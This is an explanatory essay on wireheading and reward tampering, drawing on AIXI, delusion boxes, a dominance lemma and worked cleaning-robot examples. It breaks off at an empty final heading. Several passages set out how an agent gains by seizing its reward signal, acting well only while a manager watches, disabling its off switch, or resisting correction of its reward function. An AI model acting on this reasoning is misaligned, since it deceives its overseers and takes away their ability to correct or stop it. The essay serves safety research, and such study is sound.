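# Would an agent with a perfectly accurate world model still choose wireheading?

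## Prediction, goals and the reward signal

Wireheading is a failure in which a goal-directed machine takes control of the signal that measures its success instead of achieving what its designers meant the signal to measure. The word goes back to work on animals. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a button to stimulate a pleasure centre in their own brains through an implanted electrode. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the rats kept pressing the button and forgot to eat and sleep.

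Many artificial agents learn from a reward signal, a number that a piece of equipment computes and delivers. They have no pleasure centre to stimulate, but a capable agent may find it easier to seize this equipment than to do its task. On one view, an agent does this because it doesn't understand the world or itself, and would stop if it understood both. On another, the behaviour doesn't depend on how well the agent understands either. The disagreement is about which part of the agent is at fault.

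### Model, objective and planner

An agent, in the sense that matters here, is anything that picks actions in the light of their likely results. Its world model predicts what will happen, including what the agent itself will observe, if it acts in a given way. Its objective ranks the predicted futures. A planner connects them: it goes through the available actions, takes the model's prediction for each, scores that prediction with the objective, and outputs the action with the highest score. In symbols, the chosen action is

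$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid a)\, U(h)$$

where P(h | a) is the probability that the model gives to the future h after action a, and U(h) is the score that the objective gives to that future. P carries no information about what is good, and U carries none about what is likely.

Theorists of ideal agents have long separated prediction from the choice of actions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) assigns the problem of acting well in a known environment to decision theory, and the problem of finding out what the environment is like to induction, which predicts from past data. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau define an agent by its prior beliefs about the environment, a utility function that scores every possible history of interaction, a weighting of near against distant scores, and the actions and observations available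 to it. They compare four agents that have the same prior and the same rule of choice, and differ only in their utility functions and weightings. One collects reward, one pursues a fixed goal, one tries to predict its inputs correctly, and one tries to learn as much as it can.

Real systems may not divide neatly into a world model and a planner. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) leaves open how far current models learn to make decisions implicitly, without a separate planner, when developers fine-tune them on rewards.

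### A robot that cleans an office

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated several kinds of accident with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Take a version of it with a single camera. A small program on board examines each image, estimates what share of the visible floor is clean, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. That number is the robot's reward, and the planner picks whatever actions promise the largest total over the working day. The robot can sweep and mop. It can also tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. (The photograph has a precedent in a toy grid-world of Everitt and colleagues, where an agent can add fake diamonds to its own field of view.)

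An agent's percept is everything that reaches it in one time step. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, a percept consists of an observation and a reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines it this way. The robot's percept is a camera image plus a number.

The reward channel is the physical path along which the reward number is produced and reaches the agent. For the robot, it runs from the floor through the lens and image sensor to the scoring program, and then to the memory cell that the planner reads. Textbooks usually say only that reward comes from the environment. Amodei and colleagues argue that even the score of a board game has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with broad enough powers could interfere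 with it there. The robot could rewrite its scoring program to always output 1, or it could leave the program alone and feed it the photograph.

A percept-based goal depends only on the agent's inputs, and the standard example is the sum of rewards received. A world-directed goal depends on the state of the world as the agent's model represents it, whatever the sensors show. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses notation that makes a similar distinction between an implemented reward, which is a function of the observation, and an intended reward, which is a function of the true state. Even with a world-directed goal, the robot can learn about the true state only from its percepts, and its model may be wrong about the floor.

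While the camera has a clear view, "collect as much reward as possible" and "get the floor clean" rank most of the robot's options the same way, so someone watching it mop could not easily tell which objective it has. The model predicts that putting the photograph in front of the camera would bring a run of perfect rewards and leave the floor dirty, so a robot with the first objective would rate that action highly and a robot with the second would not.

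### AIXI

Much of the theoretical debate concerns AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no computer can run. AIXI treats every computer program that could turn a sequence of actions into a sequence of percepts as a hypothesis about its environment. It discards the programs whose output contradicts its percepts so far and weights the rest by length, halving the weight for each additional bit, so that simpler hypotheses count more. For every course of action, it then calculates the weighted average of the total reward these programs predict. It takes the first step of the course with the highest average, receives a new percept and repeats the process.

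The weighted bundle of programs is AIXI's world model, a term Genewein and colleagues also use for it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* constructs AIXI by taking the standard equations for an agent that knows the true probabilities and replacing those probabilities with a universal predictor. The resulting agent is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with simpler ones counting for more.

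AIXI's only objective is that reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a limitation of the original theory and works towards a generalised AIXI that could optimise any continuous utility function.

Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They mention a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. In a dualistic self-model like this, the agent's thinking and sensing lie outside the world it predicts. AIXI cannot avoid such a model because its hypotheses are all computable programs and AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain it.

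*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such agents with embedded agents, which are physical parts of the world they predict and act on. The cleaning robot is embedded whether or not its model represents this. In *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Bensinger (2014) attributes AIXI's main defects to the dualism.

### Wireheading and reward hacking

Reward hacking is the broader term for scoring well on a measure in ways its designers did not intend, with or without tampering with the measuring process. Suppose the designers had rewarded the robot for using up bleach, because in ordinary offices more bleach goes with cleaner floors. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might then pour the bleach down the drain. The designers would have picked a bad quantity to measure, even though the meter worked correctly. When the photograph covers the lens,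 the measurement stops tracking a quantity that was sensible to measure.

Africa and Ting therefore classify wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. They think the distinction matters because a bad measure needs to be replaced with a better one, whereas preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

Tampering with an input is sometimes hard to distinguish from ordinary behaviour. A robot that turns its camera towards a corner it has already mopped also raises its score by changing what the camera sees, but designers expect cameras to turn. Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers with the input when it pushes the relation between the observation and the relevant facts beyond the range of variation the designers intended. They use "wireheading" mostly for interference with the program that computes the reward,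 whereas Africa and Ting apply it to any manipulation of the measuring process. The photograph counts as wireheading only in the wider sense, which is the sense relevant to this debate.

### The anvil and the delusion box

An agent that is part of its world can be harmed in ways that a video-game player cannot. Suppose something close to AIXI ran on a real machine, with a robot arm and an anvil within reach. All its hypotheses are programs that keep producing percepts, so none of them describes the anvil crushing the machine and ending its percepts. The agent therefore predicts that it will still receive some input after the blow, and if it is uncertain what that input will be, it may drop the anvil on itself to find out. Researchers call this the anvil problem. Bensinger suggests that an agent that has had grit on its lens might even expect a clearer view after smashing the camera.

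A better model would help here because the agent's error is a false prediction. A reward-collecting robot that correctly predicted it would get no more reward after being crushed would not crush itself with an anvil, at least if its rewards are positive. False predictions can do a lot of damage even when the agent isn't confused about itself. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it.

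Ring and Orseau's delusion box is a formal model of anything that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before they reach it. They split the environment into an inner part, which produces an observation, and a box, which applies a function to that observation before the agent receives it. Each action has two components, an instruction for the inner environment and a program for the box. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can then load any program, including one that replaces every reward with the maximum of 1.

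The photograph is a crude delusion box because it blocks the robot's view of the room, whereas a program in Ring and Orseau's box can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. They argue that a reward-seeking agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. The agent can do this without making any false predictions, since it can correctly predict both that it will receive a reward of 1 at every step and that it will neglect the inner environment. This outcome follows from the agent's equations, although nobody wanted it.

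### What "perfectly accurate" means

A perfectly accurate world model, as the term is used here, gives the true probability of every consequence of every action open to the agent. If a taped photograph has one chance in twenty of falling off within the hour, the model gives that event a probability of 5 per cent. These consequences include effects on the agent's own hardware and software, such as its camera, battery, scoring program and the processor that runs its planner, so the agent cannot make the anvil mistake. The model also covers the people in the office, so the robot's model correctly forecasts what the manager will say on finding the photograph.

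For each of their four learning agents, Ring and Orseau define a variant with full knowledge of its environment. In the equation for the value of an action, they replace the agent's prior with a distribution that puts all its probability on the true environment. They leave the utility function unchanged.

No physical robot could have a model like this. Demski and Garrabrant stress that an embedded agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it has no room for an accurate, detailed copy. They also point out that an agent that knows itself completely knows which action it will take. The usual way of working out what would follow from any other action then fails, because conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing zero by zero. The definition stipulates that questions about these other actions have true answers and that the model contains them. This idealisation is useful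 because it removes the agent's ignorance and leaves everything else about the agent unchanged.

Given an action, whether mopping or taping, a world model returns the probabilities of the possible outcomes. However accurate it is, it doesn't choose which action to take. The question is therefore about an agent that has such a model, along with an objective and a planner.

According to one argument, an agent wireheads because its predictions are correct but its objective is misdirected. Its model correctly predicts that the photograph will bring a day of perfect rewards, and its objective ranks futures by reward. No improvement in the agent's knowledge of the world or of itself would then prevent wireheading, because better knowledge would improve the model without correcting the objective.

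The counter-argument is that an agent forms goals about its own inputs only because it mistakenly pictures itself as standing outside the world and receiving those inputs from it. On this view, once the agent's model shows its sensing and thinking as ordinary parts of the world, those goals no longer have a basis. This argument extends Bensinger's complaint about AIXI.

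## Why perfect knowledge does not stop a reward maximiser

An agent like AIXI that seizes its own reward channel makes no mistake relative to its preferences, because it ends up with the future that its objective ranks highest. Bensinger contrasts this with an agent that drops an anvil on itself to see what happens, which is a mistake by the agent's own standard. Wireheading is a problem for the programmers, who were using reward to get some other job done.

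If that is right, wireheading doesn't start from a false prediction that a better world model could correct. The remark isn't a proof, but one way to test it is to write down an agent's equations, put in the true probabilities, and work out which action ranks highest.

### Four agents and a box

Ring and Orseau did this for agents patterned on AIXI. Each of their agents computes its next action from three equations:

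$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} v(ha)$$

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

$$v(h) = w\,u(h) + \max_{a} v(ha)$$

The history so far is h, ha is that history followed by an action, and hao adds the resulting percept o, which includes the reward. The top line picks the action with the highest value. The middle line calculates an action's value by averaging over the percepts that might follow it, weighted by their probabilities ρ. In the bottom line, the value of a history is the utility u of the step just reached, multiplied by a weight w for how far off that step is, plus the value of the best next action. The middle and bottom lines refer to each other, so the calculation runs through the whole tree of possible futures. The agent's world model is ρ, and its objective is u together with w.

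In this notation the delusion box is a function d from percepts to percepts. The agent supplies the code for d as part of each action, and the inner environment (for the robot, the office) has no access to that code. A learning agent has to discover by exploring that its actions include this extra part.

The four agents differ in what they score and in which future steps they count:

| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
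|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal seeker | 1 at the step when its percepts satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction seeker | 1 if it predicts its next percept correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge seeker | Minus the prior probability of all environments that still fit the history | One distant step | Not consistently |

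The reward seeker has the simplest reason. The box can return a reward of 1 for ever, while honest work brings some lower average.

The goal seeker's utility depends only on its percepts, so a fake percept satisfies the goal as well as a real one. Suppose the goal is to see an image of a spotless floor. Mopping produces that image after ten steps, while a box that fakes percepts can show it after one. If each step of delay halves the score, using the box scores 1/2 and mopping scores about 1/1000. If mopping also took one step, the box would have no advantage.

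A prediction seeker does badly in a complicated world because it makes many errors before it works out what sort of world it is in. It can become sure that its environment contains a delusion box after fewer errors, because that hypothesis is much less specific than the full truth about the environment. It then sets the box to produce a sequence it can always predict, which replaces all the data from outside.

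Only the knowledge seeker has a reason to leave the box alone. Its utility rises as its experience rules out more environments. If it uses the box to feed itself percepts of its own making, it cannot rule out any environment that contains a box, because all of them would have produced the same percepts. To narrow them down, it has to observe the world without the box altering what it perceives.

The reward seeker can still see the world while it uses the delusion box, because it overwrites only the reward number. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their percepts, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reward seeker to a human drug user, except that it can still reason and take in information, and they write that from its own perspective "it is just doing its job".

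### The same agents with the true environment

A reward seeker can still choose the box when it has nothing left to learn. Most of these agents are learners, so they are still ignorant of something, but the full-knowledge variants replace ρ in the middle equation with μ, the true environment. The reward seeker then compares a certain reward of 1 at every step from the box with the average reward for honest work, and it chooses the box as long as honest work averages less than 1.

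The learner had held back from using the box because it doubted that the box existed. Trying to use it might have achieved nothing, which counted in favour of honest work. True beliefs remove that doubt but do not change the bottom equation, where the rewards enter.

The result is slightly less general for the other agents. Ring and Orseau make the replacement in the middle equation only. That covers everything the reward seeker and the goal seeker believe, because their utilities depend on percepts alone. But the prediction seeker's utility contains its own predictor, which still uses ρ and still makes errors. If that predictor were corrected too, it would be right at every step whatever the agent did, because the environments in this model are deterministic programs. All actions would then have equal utility, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the box. Perfect knowledge can therefore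 remove the incentive to wirehead when the objective measures the agent's ignorance, which a sum of rewards does not.

Ring and Orseau present their findings as "statements" backed by "arguments", and prove only some of them. For the knowledge seeker, they argue the case of the full-knowledge variant and expect the learner to behave similarly. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, comments that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. He also points out that they don't depend on how the agent arrives at its probabilities, which makes them harder to avoid. When he replaced the AIXI-style mixture of programs with the single program that best explains the agent's history, the reasoning about self-delusion applied unchanged.

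Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the reward seeker's case in a shorter form, for an agent that acts once and receives one reward. Their example is a chess player that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A judge looks at the board and issues an inner reward. Between the judge and the agent there is a delusion function, which normally passes the inner reward on unchanged. If the agent has tampered with its sensor, the function returns 1 whatever the judge decides. The value of an action a is

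$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r$$

where B(s | a) is the probability that the agent gives to the state s after action a, and B(r | s) the probability it gives to receiving reward r in that state. The judge's inner reward doesn't appear in the formula. The agent can correctly believe that it is losing the game and correctly believe that its sensor will report 1, and only the belief about the sensor affects what it does. Everitt and Hutter say that a moderately intelligent agent with these rewards will try to win, and that it takes a sufficiently intelligent one to go for the sensor.

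An agent with a perfect model would know what its designers had meant. The cleaning robot's model, for example, includes what the manager wants. But the planner multiplies probabilities by rewards, so the manager's wishes affect the result only where they change the rewards the robot expects to receive.

### The dominance lemma

Africa and Ting give a proof for the reward seeker and state its assumptions. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world has a state s that the agent can't see directly. An action moves the world to a new state with some probability. The agent then receives an observation, which may depend on both the new state and the action. The reward depends only on the observation and lies between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by a discount γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

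Mopping is a task action, meaning that it affects what the robot observes only by changing the state of the world. Covering the lens is different, because the observation then depends on the action directly. The lemma assumes that some tampering action of this kind exists and that:

1. tampering brings an expected reward of 1, the maximum, whatever state the world is in;
2. no task action brings an expected reward above some bound r_task, which is less than 1;
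3. the agent can tamper in every state.

The conclusion is that in every state, and for every discount, tampering is worth strictly more than any task action.

The proof starts with an agent that tampers at every step. It receives 1 each time, so its total is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Since no single reward can exceed 1, no other plan can beat this total, and it is the best value available from any state.

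Now let the agent do one honest step and then act as well as it possibly can. The honest step brings at most r_task. Everything after it is worth at most 1/(1−γ), and this counts for γ times as much because it starts one step later. The whole plan is therefore worth at most

$$r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Subtracting this from the value of tampering gives

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - r_{\text{task}} = 1 - r_{\text{task}},$$

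which is greater than zero by the second assumption. So a single honest step, even with perfect play afterwards, costs the agent at least 1 − r_task.

This calculation uses the real probabilities, not the agent's estimates, so the lemma applies directly to an agent with an accurate world model. An agent with false beliefs might miss the opportunity to tamper. The agent doesn't need to know which state the world is in, because tampering is the best choice in every state. The loss from an honest step does not depend on γ, so the result holds both for an agent that looks years ahead and for one that considers only the next reward.

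The proof does not use the reward that the designers intended. The lemma applies to any agent that meets its three conditions. Africa and Ting had in mind language models that grade their own answers, and they later trained such models.

### The robot in numbers

Suppose the cleaning robot holds the photograph in front of the lens instead of taping it there, so it chooses at each step whether to cover the lens. Cleaning gives a reward of 0.7 per step, because people keep walking in with dirty shoes and the floor is never spotless. Covering the lens gives a reward of 1 per step. The discount factor is 0.9.

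Cleaning for ever is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7, and covering for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Cleaning once and covering from then on is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7, which is 0.3 less than covering straight away, the same gap as in the lemma. A robot that cleans for n steps before it picks up the photograph gets 7 + 3 × 0.9ⁿ, so it gets less the longer it waits. The total is about 8.0 for ten steps and approaches 7 as n grows.

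With these numbers, the robot covers the lens immediately. Its predictions about the floor, the photograph and the reward are all correct. Teaching it more about how dirty the floor will get would not change its choice, because the dirt does not reduce its reward once the photograph covers the lens.

### When tampering pays less than the maximum

The lemma depends on its assumptions, each of which can fail. If the office were quiet enough for the robot to keep the floor spotless, cleaning would also give a reward of 1, and covering the lens would have no advantage.

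Tampering may also take time to set up. If the robot must spend k steps finding a photograph and gets no reward in the meantime, the plan is worth 0.9ᵏ × 10, which is 7.3 for three steps and 6.6 for four. Cleaning for ever is worth 7, so the robot will search for a photograph only if it takes three steps or fewer. A more patient robot would accept a much longer search. With a discount of 0.99, cleaning for ever is worth 70 and tampering for ever 100, so the robot would search even if it took 35 steps.

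Tampering may also give a large reward once but not keep giving it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied a case like this in small grid worlds, where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, the agent had three artificial "needs" that grew over time, and it earned a bonus whenever its total discomfort fell. It could also press a button that set all the needs to zero. The bonuses over an episode added up to the discomfort at the start minus the discomfort at the end. Because the discomfort started at 0.75, pressing the button could not earn more than 0.75 in total, however often the agent pressed it. The button did not change the reward for finishing.

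Here the best plan is to press the button once or twice and still finish the task. On a simplified grid, Metoyer calculated that the ideal agent stops pressing if the penalty for each press is more than about 0.01 when the needs grow slowly, or 0.035 when they grow faster. But when he trained agents with a standard learning algorithm, only 2 of 80 runs learned to finish the main task with the button present, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the button kept their needs low and wandered almost at random, collecting less than half the total reward that a good plan would have earned. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, all 20 runs learned the task.

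These agents did make a mistake relative to their own reward, and they would have gone to the goal if they had understood their situation better. So some real cases of wireheading are failures of learning that better knowledge could fix. The lemma's case is different because the exploit gives the maximum reward at every step forever, and an agent that understands this has no reason to do anything else.

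### The threat of shutdown

The most obvious way to make tampering expensive is to switch off an agent caught doing it. Suppose that after each step with the lens covered there is a chance p that the manager notices and shuts the robot down for good, with no further reward. Covering the lens is then worth

$$V = 1 + 0.9(1-p)V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9p}.$$

This value is 10 when p is zero, 9.2 at 1 per cent, 6.9 at 5 per cent and 5.3 at 10 per cent. It falls below 7, the value of cleaning for ever, once p passes about 4.8 per cent. Above that figure, a robot with an accurate model cleans the floor even though its objective hasn't changed.

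*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* contains an example with the same structure. In its "perilous" environment, one action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything each time it is taken, and another safely gives a reward of 1. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, compared with 1 for always taking the safe one.

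A more patient robot is easier to deter because it has more future reward to lose. A risk of 0.43 per cent per step is enough to deter a robot with a discount factor of 0.99, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 would accept a risk of up to 43 per cent.

Accurate prediction can therefore stop a reward maximiser from wireheading if wireheading really does lead to punishment, and it can even make the punishment a stronger deterrent. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that AIXI, a learning agent, becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a real risk of death. Only its own death could show it otherwise, and it can't learn from that. A learning robot that got away with the photograph for a week would underestimate the danger from the manager, while a robot with a perfect model would still estimate the risk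 correctly.

But deterrence depends on where the designers put the zero on the reward scale. Martin and colleagues showed that, for these agents, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward for ever. An agent that knows its true environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are all negative. If the designers subtract 2 from every reward in the robot's example, cleaning gives −1.3 a step and covering the lens gives −1, for totals of −13 and −10. Without shutdown, the subtraction doesn't change the robot's choice, since the total for covering the lens is still 3 higher. With shutdown, the risk makes covering the lens more attractive. At a 10 per cent risk per step, its value rises from −10 to about −5.3, because shutdown would end the negative rewards.

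The threat of punishment also deters the agent only while someone can carry it out. In Bensinger's dialogue about AIXI, the programmers try to teach the agent to keep away from cliffs by pressing a punishment button. The agent notices that their hands move towards the button before each punishment, and correctly infers that there will be no punishment when the hands are gone. AIXI would have to test this at the edge of the cliff, but a robot with a perfect model would already know it. Suppose the manager has a 10 per cent chance per step of catching the robot with its lens covered, but will leave for good in eight steps. Covering the lens now is worth about 6.1, and cleaning for ever is worth 7. The best plan, worth about 8.3, is to clean until he has gone and then cover the lens with the photograph. Anyone who watched only those eight steps would think the robot was a reliable cleaner.

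Bluffing won't work against an agent with a perfectly accurate world model. If the designers announce a shutdown rule that they can't or won't enforce, the agent will accurately judge how likely enforcement is. A less accurate agent might believe them.

### Wireheading and survival

The robot could also disable its off switch so that the manager can't shut it down. If this takes three steps or fewer, and the robot earns nothing and runs no risk during them, then disabling the switch and covering the lens for ever is worth at least 7.3, which is more than honest cleaning. The calculation is the same as for the search for a photograph.

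Ring and Orseau reached a more general form of this result. In their first model, the agents are immortal and have nothing to lose by using the box. In their second, the agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which tries only to keep its original code. Its utility is 1 at each step where the code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

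"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" argues that, in a simplified case, a reward seeker with full knowledge behaves exactly like a survival agent, which values only keeping its original code intact. In this case, the environment can affect the agent only by replacing it with a "simpleton" that repeats the same action for ever and sets the delusion box to output zero. The agent still receives everything the inner environment sends, even while the box overwrites its reward. The reward seeker uses the box to give itself a reward of 1 for as long as its original code is running, and the reward drops to 0 once the simpleton takes over. The survival agent's utility is also 1 while its code is intact and 0 afterwards. Because the two agents also weight future steps in the same way, they choose the same actions.

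Few real situations are this simple, and Ring and Orseau say only that a reward seeker "can, under reasonable circumstances" behave like a survival agent. The knowledge seeker doesn't reduce to a survival agent even in theory. It needs its code intact to keep learning, but it learns nothing just by surviving, so it still has to investigate the world.

The result means that the rats that forgot to eat are a poor guide to how a reward seeker would wirehead. An agent with an accurate model knows that its reward depends on a machine that others can repair, reset or unplug, so it has good reason to keep watching them. The robot would do better to rewrite its scoring program than to cover its lens, because it could then collect a reward of 1 at every step with its camera still working. Mopping would no longer directly raise or lower its reward, but it would keep mopping if a dirty floor would bring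 the manager over to repair the robot.

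## Agents with the same knowledge that leave the signal alone

If the objective determines whether an agent wireheads, two agents with the same accurate world model should behave differently when only their objectives differ. Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker and reward seeker differ in this way, but an agent whose only goal is to learn is impractical for ordinary tasks such as cleaning. Other researchers have designed agents to do ordinary tasks, predict the world as well as a reward seeker does, and gain nothing by tampering with the signal. These designs change how an agent evaluates the outcomes it predicts, and some give less protection than they seem to.

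### Present and future standards

Designers can change the standard an agent uses to judge the future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. Each action has an ordinary part, such as a chess move, and a second part that sets the agent's utility function from then on.

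Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types in moves and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function returns the latest reward. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces this utility function with one that always returns 1.

Whether the agent types the command depends on how it values its actions. The paper compares three ways of doing this:

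$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

Here t is the present step, h_k is the history up to and including step k, γ is the discount, and u_t is the agent's current utility function. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, u_{k+1}. The other two agents use u_t for every step. Under E_ig, the agent predicts that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, however it modifies itself, while under E_re it predicts what its modified self would do.

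Suppose that good play earns 0.6 per step on average and the discount is 0.9. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose that its careless play earns only 0.1. If the agent types the command along with one last good move, the values are:

| Way of valuing actions | Keep the utility function | Set it to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Hedonistic, but predicting the careless play | 6 | 10 |
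| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The paper has a theorem for each type of agent. For a hedonistic agent, setting the utility to 1 is always optimal, because it yields 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy can yield. Everitt, Filan and colleagues add that this still holds if the agent correctly predicts how the change will affect its later actions. The agent foresees that it will play chess badly, but it still assigns that play a utility of 1.

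An ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself because it believes this won't change how it plays, so it may damage itself by accident. According to the paper, agents are typically ignorant in this sense when they are built on a dualistic picture, in which actions can never affect the agent itself.

A realistic agent makes only self-modifications that leave its behaviour optimal by its original utility function. The proof starts with an agent about to adopt a policy that would act worse, by that function, after some possible next percept. Because the agent's beliefs give every percept a positive probability, adopting the policy would lower its expected score, so keeping the old policy is better. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The theorem assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions of its percepts depend directly on the modifications, and it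 covers only the histories that the agent actually brings about.

The realistic agent differs from the ignorant one only in its self-knowledge. That knowledge makes no difference to the hedonistic agent, which needs another standard of evaluation. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives a human parallel, writing that he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his wife now, and his world model predicts that the drug would stop him valuing them.

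But the realistic chess agent's utility function still returns the latest reward. The theorem shows that the agent will keep this function, but it doesn't cover the reward that the function takes as input. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out in a footnote that such an agent might still modify the chessboard program so that it gives a high reward for a lost game. Similarly, if the cleaning robot values futures realistically and its utility is the reward it receives, it will refuse an update that makes its utility constant, but it will still cover the lens, because its current utility function assigns 10 to covering the lens and 7 to cleaning.

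### Rocks, diamonds and two kinds of tampering

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or with that program's input. A self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination is tampering with the input.

They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the rewards it is trying to collect, and everything else. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. The method can prove that an agent has no reason to influence something, but not that it has one, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

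The test world is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two numbers, each either +1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond, and the agent can flip either one by standing on a particular square. At the start, the numbers wrongly favour rocks. If the agent walks over the square where the user stands, the user corrects them.

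The diagram for an ordinary reward maximiser has two paths from the agent's action to the reward. One runs through the state of the grid, and the other, which the designers want to remove, runs through the reward function. The best plan for such an agent is to set both numbers to +1 and collect everything.

The remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that the paper traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber. At step k, the agent scores all simulated futures with the reward function it has at step k. If S_t is the state at step t and Θ_t are the numbers that define the reward function at that step, the objective changes from

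$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Θ_k is already in place when the agent chooses its next action, so that action cannot influence it and the direct path disappears. The predictions of S_t are the same in both sums.

Changing the reward function now would still affect the grid indirectly, by changing the agent's later actions. An agent that takes this into account is the realistic agent again. Because it accurately predicts its own future behaviour, it avoids both the user and the squares that flip the numbers. It therefore preserves the mistake in its reward function and keeps gathering rocks permanently.

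The alternative is an agent that plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, even though this may be false. In its plans, changing a later reward function therefore has no effect on what it does. This agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the special squares, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. It plans much as the ignorant agent does, which in this case benefits the designers. Its world model may well predict its future behaviour correctly, because the false assumption is part of how it plans, not part of the model.

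These results need assumptions, which the diagrams represent as missing arrows:

- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent might otherwise rewrite its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.
- It pays for states of the world, and does not pay for what the reward function itself will be.
- For the agent that foresees its own changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

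None of this protects the reward function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares, and the reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, and they stay there as it moves. Its actions can now affect the reward by changing how its observations relate to the world. An ordinary reward maximiser fills all four squares with fakes and walks to the goal area. Scoring futures with the current reward function wouldn't stop it, since that function counts fakes too.

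One solution is a reward function that depends on the agent's entire history of actions and observations. In the grid, it could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but designers who could write the function might as well program the policy directly.

The more useful solution, which goes back to Hibbard, is to base reward on the agent's belief state, its internal summary of what its history implies about the world. Observations then affect reward only through what the agent concludes from them. An agent that has just added a fake diamond to its view can still believe that the goal area is empty, and its reward depends on that belief. For this to work, observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going, and the reward function must interpret the belief state correctly.

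Everitt and colleagues show that the second condition may also give an agent a reason to preserve its predictive model as it is. Suppose one model represents "90 per cent sure of state 1" as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function fitted to the first model will reward the opposite behaviour under its successor. Some agents with belief-based rewards could foresee this and resist improvements to their world models, unless the reward function changes to match. As with the reward function, an agent no longer has this reason if it plans as if its present model would stay in use.

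### Scoring the model instead of the camera

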